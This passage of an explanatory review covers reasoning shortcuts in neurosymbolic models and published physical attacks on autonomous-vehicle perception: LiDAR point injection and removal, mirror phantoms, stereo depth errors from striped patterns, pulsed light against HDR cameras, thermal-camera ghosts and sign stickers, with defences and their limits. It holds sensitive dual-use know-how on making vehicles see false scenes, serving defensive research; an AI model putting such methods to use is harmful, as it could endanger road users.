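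| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model lost accuracy when the rules changed, but a lower concept score did not mean a larger loss. The CLIP model had the lowest concept score and lost the least. Its score is less certain, though, because Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate the concepts of the last two models from their internal activations. DeepProbLog also got some actions wrong, so some of its concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes rather than shortcuts. Corallo and colleagues took their driving task from this benchmark, so the concepts in their backdoor experiments may have been unreliable before any trigger appeared.

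Marconato and colleagues point out in their introduction that a shortcut does no harm if the task never changes and nobody uses the concepts for anything else. They describe an experiment by Umili and colleagues with a controller whose memory is much like a reward machine. The agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Swapping the names of the two objects did not affect that task, but would matter in a new task that needed only the gem.

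### Wrong meanings and deceived detectors

A shortcut and an attack can put the same false predicate into the rules, but they are different faults. Given an unaltered photograph of a pedestrian, the swapped detector always reports a red light, while a detector that is vulnerable to attack still reports a pedestrian. Testing the concepts on ordinary labelled images will therefore expose the swap but not the vulnerability.

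Giving symbols their intended meanings and protecting them from attack also require different training. Sinha and colleagues trained their models on concept labels, which gave the concepts their intended meanings, but small perturbations still erased most of the concepts they targeted. Conversely, adversarial training on "stop" and "go" labels alone could produce a car that consistently classifies pedestrians as red lights, even under attack.

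The two faults can also combine. Corallo and colleagues note that an attacker could in theory exploit a shortcut, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that someone might use rsbench to design such attacks. A shortcut could, for example, remove redundancy. If a pedestrian crosses at a red light, a correct detector outputs two predicates, each of which is a reason to stop. If the detector reports both as `red_light`, the rules receive only one, and missing it would let the car go.

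### Do shortcuts make attacks easier?

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* that models with shortcuts were more vulnerable to attack. They used Scallop, a logic-programming language that resembles DeepProbLog but considers only the k most probable ways to derive each answer. For each task, they compared Scallop models with an ordinary network built on the same kind of image or sound processor.

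The tasks were:

- adding handwritten digits, or counting how many are a 3 or a 4
- classifying everyday objects through 11 concepts such as "has wheels"
- identifying leaves by shape, margin and texture
- recognising spoken words through their phonemes
- Pathfinder, in which the model decides whether a line connects two dots

The attacker knew the whole model, including its rules, and altered the test inputs within a fixed limit. For the Pathfinder, digit and everyday-object images, no pixel value could change by more than 0.03. The limits for leaves and speech were tighter, so figures can be compared within a row but not always between rows. "Accuracy lost" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed, and the ranges cover different values of k.

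| Task | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, Scallop | Accuracy lost, ordinary network | Accuracy lost, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 digits | 0.975 | 0.978 | 18% | 7% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 0.283 | 0.963–0.968 | 99% | 10–11% |
| Count in 5 images | 0.975 | 0.981–0.985 | 31% | 7–9% |
| Everyday objects | 0.772 | 0.708–0.715 | 97% | 94–97% |
| Leaves | 0.863 | 0.809–0.850 | 60% | 68–79% |
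| Spoken words | 0.862 | 0.848–0.877 | 66% | 81–87% |
| Pathfinder | 0.726 | 0.727–0.734 | 71% | 97–99% |

The evidence for shortcuts comes only from Pathfinder. The Scallop model was supposed to identify where the dots were and which neighbouring pixels a line connected. Richards and colleagues plotted its outputs over the images and found that the model ignored the real dots and lines. Instead, it answered by switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. Under attack, its accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with about 0.21 for the ordinary network.

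This is a correlation in one task. Richards and colleagues did not train a Scallop model without the shortcut, so they could not measure what the shortcut contributed. Scallop also lost more accuracy than the ordinary network on leaves and spoken words, where they reported no shortcut, so something else about the Scallop models could explain the Pathfinder result. The single dot may not explain it, because although an attacker has to change only one score, an ordinary yes-or-no classifier also ends in a simple comparison of scores. A fairer test would use labels for the dots and lines to remove the shortcut, then repeat the attack.

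The plots do show an advantage of readable concepts. The two kinds of model were equally accurate, and only the plots revealed that Scallop was not doing the task as intended.

### What the remedies cost and guarantee

The formulas in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 study, applied to the car's two concepts, show how much each remedy helps. The counts are for training data that includes all four combinations.

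| Remedy | What it requires | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct actions | 26 |
| Reconstruct the scene from the concepts | a second network | 5 |
| Label one concept, `pedestrian` | a label for every training image | 3 |
| Train on emergencies too | correct actions under both sets of rules | 3 |
| Label both concepts | two labels for every training image | 0 |

Reconstruction stops the detector from merging pedestrians and red lights, because a single concept could not reproduce both, but the detector can still swap them. Labelling `pedestrian` and training on emergencies each leave the same three shortcuts. In all three, the detector identifies pedestrians correctly and errs only on whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present. A designer who cares mainly about pedestrians could accept those errors.

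Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they can take a lot of work to produce. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. With the 21 concepts in the driving data, that could be about two million combinations. Prototypes reduce the labelling by tying each concept to a few labelled examples, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses only one per concept. According to the introduction by Marconato and colleagues, prototypes can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of different concepts form clearly separate groups inside the network. Neither method prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images.

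The labels may be part of the problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes two BDD-OIA images in which pedestrians are crossing the road. The annotators marked the pedestrians as present in the image where they were the only reason to stop, but not in the one that also had a red light. A detector that learned this convention perfectly would be dangerous in the ambulance, which ignores red lights and would have no reason to stop if the detector didn't report the pedestrians.

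Training on several tasks that share the same concepts requires no concept labels, but someone has to collect correct answers for each task. An extra task can never add shortcuts, though it may not remove them all. In their introduction, Marconato and colleagues give the example of training on both the sum and the product of two digits, and mistakenly say that this leaves only the intended meanings for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). A detector that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20, because order doesn't affect either. Adding a task that asks which digit is larger would rule out this swap.

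A designer can also restrict what the detector sees. If one network gets only the traffic light and another only the road, they cannot swap the two concepts, and the car's 26 shortcuts disappear without any concept labels. However, isolating the right parts of a street scene is difficult. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) instead changes the link between network and rules. It matches each network output to exactly one logical statement, which significantly reduced shortcuts on digit tasks.

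**Measures of uncertainty** are meant to show which concepts the shortcuts affect, without removing the shortcuts. Ordinary training tends to hide which concepts are affected. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead, and an uncertain detector gives `red_light` and `pedestrian` a probability of 0.5 each. A program that treats them as independent calculates a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that neither is there, and so a 0.25 chance of "go". Training penalises that wrong answer and rewards a confident choice of either concept, right or wrong.

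*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by training several detectors and rewarding them for using different concepts to reach the same correct answers. If one detector reports a pedestrian and another reports a red light, both lead to "stop", but their disagreement shows that the concept is unreliable. In theory, a large enough group can represent all the ambiguity in the task, and groups of 5 to 10 worked well in practice, though each member has to be trained. Agreement does not prove that a concept is right, since all the detectors may have learned the same shortcut.

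Marconato and colleagues also used the disagreements to choose which concepts people should label next. This improved the concepts with fewer labels than choosing by a single model's confidence.

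## How have vehicle sensors been made to report false scenes?

Published attacks on vehicle perception cause four sorts of error: the vehicle detects an object that isn't there, misses a real one, measures the wrong distance or mislabels an object. A wrong distance can make `obstacle_ahead` true when it should be false, or the reverse, because the designer sets a maximum distance at which an object counts as "ahead".

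How much a study proves depends on whether the researchers tested the attack on recorded data, in a simulator, with a stationary sensor, on a moving vehicle, or on a commercial product. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, notes that nobody has comprehensively evaluated these attacks in changing real-world conditions.

### How the sensors measure a scene

A single camera records how much light arrives from each direction, but doesn't measure distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Its software finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted sideways between them. The distance is then

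distance = f · B / shift

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If f · B is 100, a shift of 10 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away, and a shift of 5 pixels means 20 metres.

LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes:

distance = c · Δt / 2

Here c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. The formula halves the delay because the light travels to the object and back. An echo that arrives after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. Each echo becomes a point in a three-dimensional "point cloud", and a neural network draws boxes around the groups of points that it classifies as cars, people or other objects.

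Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they can pick out a warm pedestrian in the dark. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) cites work on weaknesses in ultrasonic sensors, which vehicles may also carry.

All these calculations rest on assumptions. Stereo depth calculations are valid only if the software has matched the same point in both images, and LiDAR calculations are valid only if the echo comes from the sensor's own pulse and has travelled in a straight line. Most of the attacks below work by making such an assumption false.

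### Adding and removing laser echoes

In an injection attack, an attacker can send false laser signals to a LiDAR, which records them as points in empty space. A removal attack disrupts real echoes so that an object's points disappear.

According to the history in *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), researchers injected 140 points in 2020, 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025. The 2023 attack made two older detectors report false objects 51% to 98% of the time. In 2025, another group found that 1,000 points arranged like a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking, and that a removal attack could erase every point from a vehicle.

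Most of the earlier studies tested old detectors that process one LiDAR scan at a time. ATLAS, a benchmark for newer detectors, uses 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from a public dataset by the robotaxi company Waymo. Zhang, Panse and colleagues made 12 attacked versions of these recordings, six with injection and six with removal. Attacked and clean stretches alternate in each version. For injection, they copied the LiDAR points of real vehicles into other scenes and worked out which points would hide others. For removal, they deleted points at rates an earlier group had measured with real equipment.

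The table shows results for nine detectors. "Accuracy" is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. The injection columns show results for the attack with the most points, where the phantom car stays at one spot on the road.

| Detector (scans used) | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, injection | Phantoms detected | Accuracy, 90% of points removed | Cars missed, 90% removed | Cars missed, all removed |
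|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (1) | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 60.7 | 77% | 100% |
| LoGoNet (1, plus camera) | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 63.6 | 68% | 100% |
| PHiM (1) | 68.7 | 68.1 | 33% | 63.1 | 74% | 99% |
| CenterFormer (1) | 69.9 | 68.7 | 34% | 65.0 | 73% | 100% |
| DSVT (1) | 74.0 | 71.8 | 37% | 68.9 | 71% | 100% |
| CenterPoint-4f (4) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 45% | 66.1 | 59% | 94% |
| MSF-8f (8) | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 71.4 | 54% | 99% |
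| MSF-4f (4) | 74.7 | 74.5 | 46% | 71.7 | 53% | 100% |
| PTT (32) | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 72.3 | 50% | 99% |

The injection attack is barely detectable from accuracy scores. PTT scored 74.9 with and without the attack, although it detected half of the phantoms as vehicles. The score averages over every object in every scene, so adding one false car at a time barely changes it, even if that car could make a vehicle brake.

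Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with better ordinary accuracy resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. The table suggests that the number of scans may matter more than accuracy. DSVT, which uses one scan, is almost as accurate as the best detectors but accepted only 37% of phantoms. The four-scan version of CenterPoint is less accurate but accepted 45%. The advantage against removal depends on some points surviving, since every detector missed at least 94% of the targets when the attack removed all of them.

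The researchers suspect that a common training method causes the weakness to injection. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the points of real cars and paste them into other scenes, often ignoring what would block the LiDAR's view. An injected phantom resembles these pasted cars, which the detector has learned to accept. The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers added a memory to PHiM that compares each new scan with a prediction of the scene. Against removal, the memory cut the share of missed cars by up to 4.6 percentage points, but it made almost no difference when all the points were gone. Against injection, PHiM accepted more phantoms in five of six settings. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the explanation more directly.

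Detectors that use several scans rely mostly on the latest one. In one removal test, a single attacked scan raised the four-scan CenterPoint's failure rate from 0 to about 47%, and four consecutive attacked scans raised it to about 90%. After one clean scan, the rate dropped to about 15%, although the other three scans were still false. These detectors therefore recover quickly once an attack stops, but a reward machine or another symbolic program with memory might not.

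Keeping only detections with a confidence above 0.7 would still leave at least a fifth of the detected phantoms for most detectors and injection settings. Adding a camera didn't reliably help either. LoGoNet also uses camera images, which the attack left unchanged, but it detected more phantoms than three of the four other single-scan detectors and as many as the fourth. An explicit rule could require the two sensors to agree, but a network that combines their data does not necessarily do so.

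The success rates depend on a strict definition of detection, which requires the volume shared by the detected box and the target's box to be at least 70% of their combined volume. A car might brake for an object, real or phantom, even if its box fits badly, so the injection rates could understate the danger and the removal rates could overstate it. All the ATLAS results come from altered recordings, and the researchers say tests with real spoofing equipment are still needed.

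### Phantoms and blind spots from mirrors

Mirrors can deceive a LiDAR without any false laser signals. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the LiDAR reports

measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object

and puts the object in a straight line behind the mirror. With 6 metres to the mirror and 4 more to a wall, part of the wall appears 10 metres away, where there may be only open road. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real obstacle, so that the LiDAR gets no echo from it.

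*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) tested both effects with a commercial LiDAR on a real car. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system that passes the output of a neural object detector (here, CenterPoint) to a planner. This arrangement is close to a neurosymbolic controller, although the planner is conventional software rather than a readable logic program.

In the removal tests, the car was stationary and the obstacle was a traffic cone. The cone vanished from the point cloud at every mirror angle tested, and Autoware's map marked its position as free space. These tests covered only perception, so they didn't show whether the car would have driven into the cone.

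In the phantom tests, Autoware classified the reflected points as a car with up to 74% confidence. When Autoware drove at 8 km/h, it stopped for the phantom in every successful attack, though the failure rate can't be determined from this result. Depending on the mirror's angle, the phantom appeared well before a turn or so late that the car braked violently. Yahia and colleagues write that "the Autoware stack performed exactly as it was designed to", and attribute the weakness to the sensor's interaction with the physical world.

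They also built a model of the phantoms from their measurements and used it in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill in roughly a second, and the car behind ran into it. All three mirror arrangements they list ended in a collision. But the following car used only simple rules for keeping its distance, so the simulation can't show how often real drivers would crash.

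Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a defence. It showed no heat where the phantom car appeared, and the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool rectangle against the warm road. They acknowledge that hot weather can reduce this contrast. A real object at the same temperature as the road would also give no heat signal, so a system that ignored every LiDAR detection without a heat signal might ignore real obstacles. They also propose a monitor that would flag disagreements between LiDAR and cameras or radar, but only as a concept.

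Removing echoes can also make a vehicle lose track of where it is. Many vehicles find their position by matching the current point cloud with an earlier scan or a stored map. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) hid the parts of the scene that contributed most to this match, which reduced the accuracy of three matching networks on recorded data and made Autoware's estimated position drift. A test with real objects reproduced the effects found in the recordings.

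An attack that falsifies the car's position can affect rules that rely on trusted context, such as a map. If the car uses the map to check whether the next junction has a traffic light, a position error could make it read the wrong entry, even if the attacker hasn't altered the map.

### Wrong distances from stereo cameras

Stereo software can miscalculate distance when a scene contains a repeating pattern, such as stripes. The stripes look much alike, so the software may match one in the left image with its neighbour in the right. In the earlier example, an object 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the match is wrong by 5 pixels, the software puts the object at either 20 metres or 6.7 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

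Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this weakness to control the reported distance of real obstacles. They found it in two classical matching algorithms and three neural networks, and also tested two commercial cameras and a system that combines stereo with LiDAR. With one camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

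This attack can give a predicate the wrong value even when the object's label is correct. Suppose the car sets `obstacle_ahead` to true when any object is within 15 metres. If a van is 10 metres away but the camera reports it at 30, the detector labels the van correctly, but `obstacle_ahead` is false when it should be true. Checking only the labels would miss the error.

In a driving test with a real vehicle, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the system had judged part of a vehicle to be closer than it was. The researchers also demonstrated the attack in the CARLA simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Making an object appear farther away than it is could be more dangerous, since the car might brake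 too late.

Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker, so a defence would be useful even to a manufacturer that doesn't expect attacks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences didn't work. Their own defence detects and suppresses false depths using scores for how alike two image patches are. In a repeating pattern, several matches can score almost equally well, which suggests that the best one may be wrong. For neural networks, which don't necessarily compare patches in this way, they changed the models themselves.

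*DoubleStar* (2021) had already exploited false matches to create phantom obstacles, by getting stereo software to treat two separate spots of light as one nearby object. But as *DepthVanish* (2025) points out, most earlier attacks on stereo vision altered stored images and assumed full knowledge of the model.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras capture scenes that are partly bright and partly dark by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). The merging software is designed for lighting that stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed light to make some exposures much brighter than others, which can spoil the merged picture.

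They tested the effect in simulation and on eight camera platforms, most of them commercial products, and the results varied widely. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light, and on a Wyze home security camera, a third were. Three other cameras produced frames that were mainly brighter. An attacker who doesn't know how a particular camera merges its exposures therefore can't be sure what false scene the attack will create.

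The darkening figures compare the pulsed light with other lights, not with the original scene. The Wyze camera's typical brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 with a steady light and 9.0 with the pulsed light, so the attack left the picture only slightly darker than the original night scene. Still, the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode in all ten attack trials and in none of the trials with steady or randomly flashing light. One camera without HDR also darkened by at least half in 27% of frames compared with steady light, so HDR merging doesn't explain every effect. The attack weakened with distance and with more surrounding light on both cameras tested under different conditions.

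The vehicle test ran openpilot, a driver-assistance program, on a comma 3X, a commercial device. The car stayed parked, with the light close to the camera and pointing straight at it. The image of a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23% of frames. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, though glare covered other parts of the picture. The screen normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but it showed neither during the attack.

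Domeke and colleagues stress that they observed only the screen and can't tell which part of openpilot failed. Designers of symbolic programs should still plan for missing outputs, because the car with one rule would treat a missing obstacle report as a clear road.

The proposed defence compares each exposure with its expected brightness and leaves out any that doesn't match. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. But the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, always in the same position, and they couldn't install the defence in a commercial camera. Their unoptimised program added about 0.11 seconds per picture, which would limit a camera to about nine pictures a second.

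### Heat and thermal cameras

A thermal camera must fit a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of grey levels. Suppose a street scene covers 20 degrees and the camera spreads them evenly over 256 levels. A pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background then differs from it by 128 levels. If a hot object stretches the range to 100 degrees, the difference falls to about 26. Real cameras use more sophisticated methods to preserve contrast, but *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie et al., 2026) showed that a heat source can push these methods towards an even spread and make pedestrians fade from view.

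Researchers have found two ways to create phantoms in thermal camera images. A thermal camera's readings drift, so every few minutes it calculates a new correction for each pixel. If a heat source stays in view, the correction can include some of its heat, which is then subtracted from later images, leaving a silhouette that persists for minutes after the source has gone. Heat can also reflect inside the camera and produce a "ghost" elsewhere in the image.

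The researchers added these effects to recorded images, then tested three commercial cameras on a ground robot and on a car travelling at 40 km/h. The table gives the results from the car, with ranges and minimums across three object detectors.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected after faulty correction |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 92% |
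| XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 84% |

In at least one set of night-time tests, the researchers adjusted the FLIR camera's contrast setting to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. A 100% failure rate under such conditions doesn't mean that the attack would work on every street. The driving tests measured only what the detectors found in the images, and no controller acted on the results. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that false obstacles of this kind can trigger emergency braking, and the next step would be to test whether they do.

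According to the same survey, vehicles often give thermal detections more weight when ordinary cameras struggle, for example at night or in fog. An attack on the thermal camera would then affect the sensor the vehicle relies on most. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine thermal and ordinary images, using recordings in which they altered only the thermal images. Both networks had scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for detecting pedestrians. The attack lowered one score by 0.80 and the other by 0.31. Ghosts produced false pedestrians in up to 98% of images, even though the ordinary images showed nobody.

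The researchers designed a separate defence for each weakness. The first ignores sudden peaks of heat when adjusting contrast, which raised detection of a stationary pedestrian to between 96% and 100%. The second stops correcting a pixel if its correction keeps growing in the same direction. It removed a false silhouette and didn't erase a real pedestrian who stood in front of the camera for five minutes. The third uses the position of the heat source to predict where ghosts will appear and suppresses them, and it succeeded in every test. The researchers tested all three defences against the original attacks, so it is unclear how well they would work against an attacker who had studied them.

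### Wrong labels

An attacker can also make the network misinterpret accurate sensor measurements, as with the stickers on road signs described earlier. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 well-known methods of creating adversarial examples but marks only two as physical attacks. A high success rate on stored images is therefore weak evidence that an altered sign would deceive a passing car.

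When such an attack works, a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. If the detector misses a stop sign, the program may still stop because of another fact, such as a junction on the map. If the detector reports the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, that label may also give the program a reason to keep going.

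## When does a false detection become a wrong driving decision?

Autoware, the open-source driving system in the mirror tests, and Apollo, a similar system from Baidu, both have a perception-to-symbol interface, though people don't usually call them neurosymbolic. Both use programmed rules to decide whether the car should keep going, stop or change lanes, based on a list of detected objects with their labels, positions and speeds. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported that planners in industrial driving systems generally worked this way, partly because learned planners are hard to debug and hard to hold to safety rules.

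Other systems learn to map sensor data directly to steering. They have no explicit list of objects, so an attacker can't feed a false named fact to a rule, and an investigator can't look for one in a log. Attacks on their cameras or LiDAR can still cause wrong actions, but findings about how an error passes from one stage to the next only partly apply to them. *SoK*, the survey of attacks on vehicle perception, covers only the modular design.

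### From a phantom car to the brake

*SoK* analysed 121 studies of attacks and defences. For each attack, it drew a graph in which each point is an error and each arrow is labelled with the condition under which one error causes the next. The table follows one of its examples, a phantom car that an attacker creates by LiDAR spoofing, through the system.

| Stage | What the stage does | What the phantom needs to get through |
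|---|---|---|
| Detection | finds objects in each scan or image | enough false points to resemble a car |
| Fusion | merges the results from different sensors | LiDAR data that outweigh a camera image of an empty road |
| Tracking | links detections over time | repeated detections that fit together |
| Prediction | estimates where each object will go | a steady track of a moving object |
| Planning | chooses the car's action | a present or predicted position close to the car's path |

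Sensor fusion stops many attacks on a single sensor, because an object that disappears from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. It doesn't stop all attacks, and a camera-assisted detector still accepted phantoms in the ATLAS tests. Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation with fusion. Most published success rates therefore apply to systems with less redundancy than a real car has.

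How long an error lasts matters because trackers tolerate brief ones. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after missing it in ten consecutive frames, and an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames, independently. The chance of hiding him in all of a given ten frames is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per frame, it is about 90%. Tracking can also help the attacker, since a tracker that fills short gaps in the detections of a real pedestrian will do the same for a phantom that is detected intermittently.

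How long an attack must last depends on the system. The stereo-camera attack that made a real vehicle brake took only half a second. By contrast, one study in the survey found that sustaining a false prediction for six frames was much harder than causing it in a single frame.

A fake object has to be close to make a car brake hard, but nearby objects produce dense LiDAR points and detailed images, which are difficult to fake. *SoK* reports that spoofing an object less than 5 metres from a modern sensor remains difficult. An attacker may instead be able to fake a more distant object that appears to be heading into the car's path. The planner can then brake for a predicted collision if the false track lasts long enough and moves consistently.

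An error that affects planning indirectly also needs particular conditions to cause a crash. A missed obstacle directly ahead can cause one almost anywhere, but a missed stop sign does so only if other traffic is crossing. The stop-sign predicate is therefore decisive in some scenes and redundant in others, in the sense used earlier.

Details of the software can also block attacks they weren't designed to stop. Apollo smooths the paths of detected objects and makes no prediction for objects that move too slowly. In one published attack, small errors in a parked car's position led a neural network to predict that the car would move. Apollo would not have made a prediction for that car. An experiment that connects only a detector, a tracker and a predictor can miss such filters and lead researchers to overestimate the danger.

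It can also miss connections that make errors worse. *SoK* describes a test on recorded drives in which an object's label was briefly switched between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker treated it as two different objects and discarded the real car's history, so the predictor had no forecast for it. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position made the predictor forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, even though detection and tracking were working correctly. *SoK* presents both tests as proofs of concept, and no planner acted on the results.

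The conditions in the graphs come from expert judgement, not measurement. Two experts drew each graph independently and settled their differences by discussion. Fifteen outside researchers then checked graphs of studies they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty. The graphs are a good checklist of what an attack needs, but they can't give the probability that it will succeed.

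### Traffic signs on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how often published attacks work on commercially sold cars. They drove four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States, past signs on the roof of a car park. Each car recognised stop signs, speed-limit signs or both, and displayed them to the driver.

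Three earlier groups had designed stickers that hide a sign from a neural network. Wang and colleagues reproduced the three methods as closely as they could. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available networks and hoped the effect would transfer to the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of three methods, two networks and five pairs of car and sign, running each three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

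| Car | Sign | Hiding attacks that worked | Does the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, so an attacker could rely on them against that car. But only 2 of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.7%), whereas the original studies reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they transferred their attacks between research networks. One of the methods had previously fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model, but it failed against all four cars in this test.

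Looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found a behavior they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. They kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took, whereas ordinary tracking usually keeps an object for no more than about three seconds.

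The memory works like an "or" rule applied over time:

`sign_ahead ← sign_detected_now ∨ sign_detected_earlier`

To hide a real sign, the attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To plant a false one, a single success is enough. Suppose the car has m such moments while approaching the sign, and the attack works at each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

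P(real sign stays hidden) = x^m

P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but plants a false one 97% of the time. The usual measure, average success per frame, is 50% in both cases. The two-sensor "either" rule has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of earlier attacks using a version of these formulas in which x can vary with distance. The attacker had full knowledge of the network. The three hiding methods had average success rates per frame of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%, but with memory the rates fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%.

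The calculation reversed the ranking of two attacks from an earlier study. In single frames, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the false-sign attack. With memory, the false-sign attack succeeded in 87.6% of cases and the hiding attack in 45.1%. When the attacks had to transfer to other networks, the false-sign attack succeeded in 64.2% of cases and the hiding attack in 12.4%.

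These figures come from research networks. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so the danger of false signs is a prediction based on the observed memory. The calculation also multiplies probabilities as if success at each distance were independent, although the same sticker is in view throughout. If an attack tended to either succeed at every distance or fail at every distance, both probabilities would move back towards x and the gap between them would narrow.

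Memory can't be the only reason the attacks did so badly. Car 1 had no such memory yet withstood all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Differences between the research networks and the cars' own networks probably matter too. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor.

The slow test speed may also have favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, so 50 metres took about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack works with a probability of 0.9 in each second, the formula gives about a 10% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and about 66% at 30 mph. However, a car on a real road might also find the sign on a stored map, which couldn't happen on the roof. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested used maps this way.

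They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also tested only whether a physical change to a sign could remove its symbol from the car's display, not whether the car would then drive through a junction.

### Planners that stopped for harmless objects

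A planner can also make the wrong decision when every fact it receives is true. Wan and colleagues showed this in 2022 with the rule-based planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They gave the planners exact object data from a simulator, so that no detector could be at fault, and looked for violations of the property

`safe_to_drive → ¬stop`

where the arrow means "implies". Safety rules normally run the other way and require the car to stop if there is an obstacle. A car that never moves obeys those perfectly.

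The hard part was defining `safe_to_drive`, for which Wan and colleagues derived conditions from ordinary driving norms. For example, boxes and parked bicycles must be off the road, and pedestrians must not be heading into the car's lane. Other vehicles must be following the car or keeping out of its way. If every added object meets its condition, the planner should continue as before.

Their program, PlanFuzz, started from simulated drives in eight kinds of situation, such as following a lane or crossing a junction. It added objects that met the conditions and ran the planner. It kept the scenes that came closest to producing a wrong decision, altered them and tried again. It judged closeness by comparing numbers inside the planner's code, such as the width of the free space and the width the car required. PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw, compared with 208 seconds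 for random sampling. A general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could prevent a car from reaching its destination, usually by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

One of Apollo's flaws comes down to simple arithmetic. The planner kept 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object, even one outside the lane. In an urban lane 2.7 metres wide with objects just beyond both edges, that left

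2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

for a car whose width the program set at 2.11 metres. The planner concluded that an empty lane was blocked. A margin that is sensible for one object on a wide road closed a narrow road completely.

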